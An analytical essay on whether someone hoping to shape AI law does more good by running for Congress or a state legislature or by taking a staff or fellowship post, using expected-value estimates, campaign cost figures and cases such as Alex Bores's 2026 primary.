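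The California Health Benefits Review Program, at the University of California, analyzes bills that would change what health insurance must cover, normally within 60 days. Each analysis estimates the effect on costs and public health and arrives while the legislature is still considering the bill. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, all the legislators interviewed chose independent research agencies like this one as the most practical way to get more evidence into health policy. Their choice suggests that politicians will use advice on a specific bill if it comes in time for the vote, though it doesn't prove that the agency improves laws.

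Dye examined the witnesses at congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 and found that academics made up a larger share when the subject was new. As an issue matured, the share from think tanks and federal agencies grew. Researchers who want to influence AI law through testimony may therefore have already had their best opportunity, except on newer questions such as AI systems that do AI research.

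### How differently the parties use science

Even timely, neutral advice will not reach both parties equally. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, 2025) traced the research cited in documents from congressional committees and think tanks since 1995. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled committees. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks was larger, about five to one. The two sides cited mostly different papers, with an overlap of 5% or 6%.

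A committee may cite a paper to defend a decision it has already made, so a citation doesn't show that the research changed anyone's mind. But Furnas and colleagues also surveyed people working in politics and policy, and found a similar divide in trust. About 96% of the Democrats trusted scientists to produce unbiased knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans.

This makes the choice of messenger important. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong studied members who joined a new committee mid-session and so suddenly gained access to more expertise. Colleagues who already trusted them, including some from the other party, began to follow their votes on that committee's subjects. A Republican who would ignore a scientific report may still listen to a colleague who has read it, so an adviser's best chance of influencing that Republican's vote may be to convince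 the colleague first.

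## Comparing a run for office with a staff or advisory post

A software engineer who wants to influence AI law could apply for a congressional fellowship or spend eighteen months running for Congress. A seat carries far more power than a fellowship, but most candidates never win one. An expected-value estimate compares the two by multiplying what the engineer would achieve in each position by the chance of getting it. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the estimate is more useful for finding which guesses most affect the comparison than for its totals.

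### Published estimates

In 80,000 Hours' first estimate of this kind, *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, Christiano (2014) guessed that the potential influence was very high even though the chances were low.

80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) estimated that roughly one in 330 people who had worked as congressional staff would serve in Congress at some point. It based this on about 100,000 current and former staff aged 40 to 75, of whom 102 were in Congress, and on membership turning over about three times in those 35 years. The article guessed that one in eight staff want a seat, which raises the odds for those people to about one in 40. For Harvard Law School graduates who also wanted a seat, the estimate was between one in eight and one in 12.

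These odds cover a whole career, which may include several campaigns, while the 5% chance for a technically trained newcomer in 2018 was for a single election. They also depend heavily on the guess about how many staffers want a seat. If one in four did, the odds would be about one in 80. And 80,000 Hours couldn't tell how much staff work helps people win and how much it attracts people who would have won anyway.

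The same article estimated the value of a seat by dividing the $4 trillion federal budget among 535 members, which gives about $7.5 billion each. If members could redirect a tenth of that, each would control $750 million a year, and a 1% chance of a seat would be worth $7.5 million a year. But this estimate treats a first-term member like a committee chair and leaves out the person who would otherwise hold the seat. If that person would have spent half of the $750 million equally well, the value of winning falls by half.

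### Setting up the comparison

The value of a run is:

chance of winning × difference made in office + effects of the campaign − costs

A winning candidate's effect on the issue is how much more they do for it in office than the next most likely winner would have done. The campaign also has effects, such as publicity, whether or not the candidate wins. Running uses the candidate's time and donors' money, and the value of both depends on what they could have achieved elsewhere.

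For a staff post, the sum is simpler:

chance of getting the post × difference from the next-best applicant × years in the post − cost of applying

We can compare a run for office with a staff or advisory post by measuring both in "aide-years." One aide-year is what a technically trained aide working on AI adds in a year, compared with the person the office would otherwise have hired.

Kao and Ji's study of House payrolls allows a rough estimate of how many years of an aide's work equal one year of a member's. If staff account for 40% of the difference between offices, and six aides work on legislation, each aide accounts for about 7% and the member for up to 60%, or up to nine times as much. Staff account for a smaller share, 20% to 25%, for bills that passed the House, which would make the member worth about 18 to 24 aides. A plausible range is therefore 10 to 20 aide-years for each year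 in the House, although this relies on counting bills rather than judging them.

Neyman's guess in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* implies that Bores's seat would be worth between 10 and 100 careers in AI policy. He was partly counting what Bores might do later, including a 4% chance of becoming a senator and a 4% chance of joining the cabinet.

The estimate of 2 to 10 aide-years for a state legislator is little more than a guess. The top of the range might fit a member of the California or New York legislature who can pass an AI law. In a part-time chamber with hardly any staff, a member may achieve only slightly more than a good aide in Washington.

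### Three campaigns and a fellowship

Suppose that each winner serves six years, and that the next most likely winner would have done 30% of the same work on AI. The winner then makes a difference of 70%. For a newcomer to a congressional primary with a 5% chance, the expected gain is:

0.05 × 15 × 0.7 × 6 = 3.2 aide-years

| Option | Chance of success | Value per year, in aide-years | Expected gain before costs, in aide-years |
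| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer in a crowded congressional primary | 5% (2–10%) | 15 (10–20) | 3.2 (0.4–11) |
| Sitting state legislator seeking an open, safe House seat | 30% (20–50%) | 15 (10–20) | 19 (4–54) |
| First run for a state legislature | 15% (5–40%) | 5 (2–10) | 3.2 (0.2–22) |
| Application for a fellowship | 10% (2–25%) | 1 | 0.3 (0.02–1.3) |

(The ranges for the three campaigns also let the winner's difference vary from 30% to 90%. The fellowship row uses three years in Congress, with a range of one to five. Each range combines all the lowest or all the highest inputs, so the extremes are unlikely.)

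The 30% for a sitting state legislator is Neyman's April 2026 estimate for Bores, up from his initial 20%. Neyman gave Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 50% to 60%.

The 15% figure for a first state race comes from Massachusetts. In 2024, 312 people ran for the legislature's 200 seats and 22 of the winners were new, according to OCPF, the state's campaign finance office. About 178 of the candidates were re-elected incumbents, so 22 of the other 134 won, or 16%. A candidate who waits for an open seat should do better, though Ballotpedia's *Annual State Legislative Competitiveness Report* (2024) found fewer open seats nationwide than in recent elections.

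TechCongress accepts fewer than one applicant in fifty. The 10% figure is a guess at the chances of a strong applicant who tries several programs. A failed application takes only a few days, so the low expected gain shouldn't deter anyone from applying. Someone who already has an offer and stays on as an ordinary aide for two years after the fellowship can expect about three aide-years. That is almost the same as the newcomer's expected gain from running for office, and it doesn't require a campaign.

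### What a race costs

Naughton, 314 Action's founder, told Times Higher Education that running for Congress takes 100 hours a week. Elaine DiMasi, a physicist, quit her job at a national laboratory to run in 2018. Eric Ding gave up his post at Harvard because he expected opponents to call him an outsider if he kept it. Someone who campaigns for eighteen months when they could have had a staff job gives up a year and a half of work as an aide.

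In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *How the money chase governs our elections*, the political scientist Danielle Thomsen said that top fundraisers in House races now raise an average of $200,000 to $300,000 in their first quarter. She said about 30% of candidates who don't already hold the seat put at least $10,000 of their own money into the campaign before the primary. Fundraising continues after a win, because new members who give more to the party's campaign committee get better committee seats.

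Fundraising totals vary widely even within one primary. In Arizona's 1st district, the FEC's *Financial Activity of 2023 and 2024 House Campaigns* (2025) lists one Democrat who raised about $297,000 and another who raised $2.8 million, nearly all of it his own money. Amish Shah, who won the nomination, raised $6.3 million for the primary and general election together.

This money reduces funding for other AI policy work if it comes from a donor who would otherwise have paid for AI fellowships, but not if it comes from a candidate's cousin. Neyman guessed that it takes $500,000 to $1 million to start one career in AI policy. If that career lasts five years, each year of an aide's work costs $100,000 to $200,000.

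Suppose the newcomer raises $1 million, a quarter of it from people who would otherwise have funded such careers. At $150,000 per aide-year, that quarter costs 1.7 aide-years:

3.2 − 1.5 − 1.7 = 0

The run then achieves no more than the job and the donations would have. The cause would lose about five aide-years if all the money came from AI policy donors and gain 1.7 if none did, so the source of the money can change the ranking even when the candidate's chances stay the same.

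By the same conversion, the $19 million that super PACs favoring AI safety spent on Bores would pay for about 127 aide-years. In the central estimate, even a guaranteed win would be worth only 63 aide-years (15 × 0.7 × 6). The spending makes sense only if the donors valued the seat much more highly or expected the race to influence other politicians. At the top of Neyman's range, a seat is worth 100 careers, or 500 aide-years, so the spending would be worth as much as the aides it could have funded if it raised the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

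Donors don't know how much their money raises a candidate's chances, either. *Epistemic spot check* reran Neyman's estimate of the cost of one extra percentage point for Bores, using ranges instead of single numbers. The middle half of the results ran from $36,000 to $380,000. The cost of gaining a vote affected the results most. The calculation didn't estimate what Bores would do in office. In December 2025, Neyman nevertheless rated donations to Bores about 25 times as valuable as donations to standard AI safety charities.

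### Giving up a state seat

A sitting state legislator has better odds than a newcomer but may have more to lose. In many states, a legislator whose own seat is up in the same year has to give it up to run for Congress. If the legislator could have held the state seat for another six years, those years would be worth 21 aide-years (5 × 0.7 × 6) under the central assumptions, slightly more than the 19 from the congressional run.

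The run breaks even when the chance of winning is about one in three (21 ÷ 63). The threshold rises to two in three for an effective legislator in a powerful state, whose work is worth 10 aide-years a year. If Congress is about to preempt state AI laws, a state seat might be worth only 2 aide-years a year, and the threshold falls to about 13%.

Scott Wiener had much less at stake. His state Senate term lasts until 2028, when term limits would have forced him out, so if he had lost, he could have served the remaining two years.

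A first run for a state legislature costs far less than a congressional campaign. In *NH state representative races are not for sale*, Citizens Count found no finance reports for about half of New Hampshire's 2024 candidates and assumed that they had spent under $1,000 each. Those who reported raised $5,001 on average. Massachusetts state Senate candidates averaged $70,311. Even if AI policy donors supplied all $70,311, that money would fund only about half an aide-year. Subtracting this and another half aide-year for the candidate's time leaves a net gain of just over two aide-years.

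Running for a seat that could decide control of a chamber costs much more. Spotlight PA (2024) found average spending of $1.1 million in competitive races for the Pennsylvania House in just the five months after the primary. Winning can also mean a pay cut, since state legislators earn less than $45,000 on average, according to 80,000 Hours.

### When the main rival agrees

A candidate's odds of winning don't show who would win otherwise. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman gave Lasher a 55% chance, Bores 30% and Jack Schlossberg 15%. On those odds, Lasher would win about 79% of the time if Bores lost (55 ÷ 70). Lasher also supported AI regulation, so he would probably have done much of the same work.

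Suppose that 30% of Bores's work on AI would not happen under Lasher, and 70% would not happen under Schlossberg. The weighted average is then 38% (0.79 × 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.7). The expected gain from the run falls from 19 aide-years to about 10, although Bores's chance of winning is unchanged.

Neyman's estimate that Bores's election would lower existential risk by 1 in 5,000 does not separately account for Lasher's views. If Neyman assumed a replacement with no interest in AI, accounting for them would reduce the estimate to about 1 in 13,000.

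Donors on the other side had the same problem. After the primary, Dean Ball, then about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, because Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centers and Bores didn't (Politico, *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*).

Winning a seat does more for technology regulation when the person likely to hold it otherwise opposes regulation or ignores it. But such a seat may be harder to win if the rival's indifference reflects what the district's voters want.

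### What a losing campaign leaves behind

Most campaigns lose, so their side effects matter a lot. A defeat can raise a candidate's profile. Abdul El-Sayed lost Michigan's 2018 Democratic primary for governor by 52% to 30% and won a U.S. Senate seat eight years later. The physicist Rush Holt lost his first race for Congress in 1996 and won in 1998. Bores discussed AI policy on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* a month after his primary.

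But these are people whose names are still familiar. Times Higher Education also profiled Ding, the stem cell researcher Hans Keirstead and the computer scientist Patrick Madden in 2018, and none of them has reached Congress. 80,000 Hours warns that candidates typically get only a few chances before others see them as unable to win. Running can also be unpleasant. *It's really hard to run for political office*, by a losing House candidate, describes hundreds of people who spent a lot of time hating the candidate, most of them on the far left rather than the right.

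The effect on other politicians could outweigh everything else in the estimate. If Bores's defeat persuaded one other committed member of Congress to drop AI for two years, the loss would be 21 aide-years (15 × 0.7 × 2), more than the expected gain from a run like his. The gain would be just as large if the race encouraged one member to take up the issue for two years.

According to *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, most political committees before 2024 spent money so that politicians would take their calls first. The threat of attack advertisements against a committee's critics used to be rare, and it gives politicians a stronger reason to stay quiet.

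Neyman's contacts in Washington had thought Leading the Future's attacks on Bores were working, but by June a person familiar with the group's strategy had told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, dismissed this as spin. Carson had an obvious interest in describing the defeat that way, but Leading the Future would probably be more willing to repeat the attack if it had worked well.

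Donors can also learn from a defeat. After Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon, *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* suggested that the information gained might be worth more than the race had cost. The next two candidates many of these donors backed, Bores and Wiener, were experienced legislators from the places they hoped to represent. That fits the lessons of Flynn's race, although both men may have attracted support simply because they had written AI safety bills.

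### When candidates come mostly from one party

Flynn, Bores and Wiener are all Democrats, and many of their early supporters came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. *EA Shouldn’t Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*, an essay published after Flynn's defeat, reported that only about 3% of the movement's members identify as right-wing. It argued that members elected to Congress would have to vote on every subject, so the public would come to associate the movement with one party's positions. It recommended trying to influence existing officials instead.

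Campaigns add to this problem because candidates have to appeal to their own party's voters. When Bores entered the race, he pointed to Donald Trump's close ties to rich technology executives. That message makes sense in a Manhattan primary, but a Republican senator who might support safety tests would have little reason to like it.

An issue can benefit when one party backs it. The party can put a bill on the agenda as soon as it wins a majority, and its activists will complain if it doesn't. But the bill may stall whenever the other party holds the Senate or the presidency, as could happen to a Democratic AI bill in 2027.

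Donating to candidates can also make it harder to get a staff job. Neyman estimated a 50% chance that a present or future administration screens applicants by their political donations. If one does, he guessed, a donation to a Democrat would keep a policy researcher out of a federal job 40% of the time, which makes the overall chance 20%. He advised most AI policy researchers with no recent record of donating to Democrats against giving small amounts such as $250.

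This makes a Republican who supports AI regulation unusually valuable. Few other Republicans would do the same work, so perhaps 90% of what that person achieved in office would not have happened otherwise, rather than 40% or 70%. Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah shows that such a candidate can win a state primary even after resisting the White House. The movement has few people on the right, so finding more such candidates will be difficult.

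### Starting with a staff job or a state seat

Many politicians do several of these jobs in turn. *Experience, Institutions, and Candidate Emergence* found that an additional term in a state legislature doubles a person's chance of winning a seat in Congress, mostly because more experienced legislators are more likely to run for one, which only about 4% of state legislative candidates ever do. Someone already determined to run for Congress should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

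Starting with a state seat doesn't necessarily improve the odds of reaching Congress. An engineer with a 15% chance of winning a state seat, and then a 30% chance of moving up, has a 4.5% chance of reaching Congress (0.15 × 0.3), about the same as the newcomer's 5%. But the engineer can work on state laws along the way, and a failed first campaign takes months and costs tens of thousands of dollars, instead of taking years and costing a million. Working as an aide for a few years beforehand would give the engineer some influence from the start, as well as contacts and practice in drafting bills.

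The longer route may put someone in office too late to shape AI policy. Someone who starts a fellowship in January 2028 could run for a state legislature in 2030 and for Congress in 2032, and would take a House seat in January 2033. A direct run in 2028 could win a seat four years earlier. 80,000 Hours recommends electoral politics to people who expect AI to transform society soon, because elections produce results within a year or two. That advice suits a sitting legislator with a strong chance in 2028 better than an engineer starting from nothing, who could be working on bills in a congressional office before the next election.

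Candidates can also limit their losses by withdrawing early. Madden, the computer scientist, was preparing to run in upstate New York in 2017 when Anthony Brindisi, a Democratic state legislator, entered the race. Madden dropped out a week later and campaigned for Brindisi, who won the seat in 2018.
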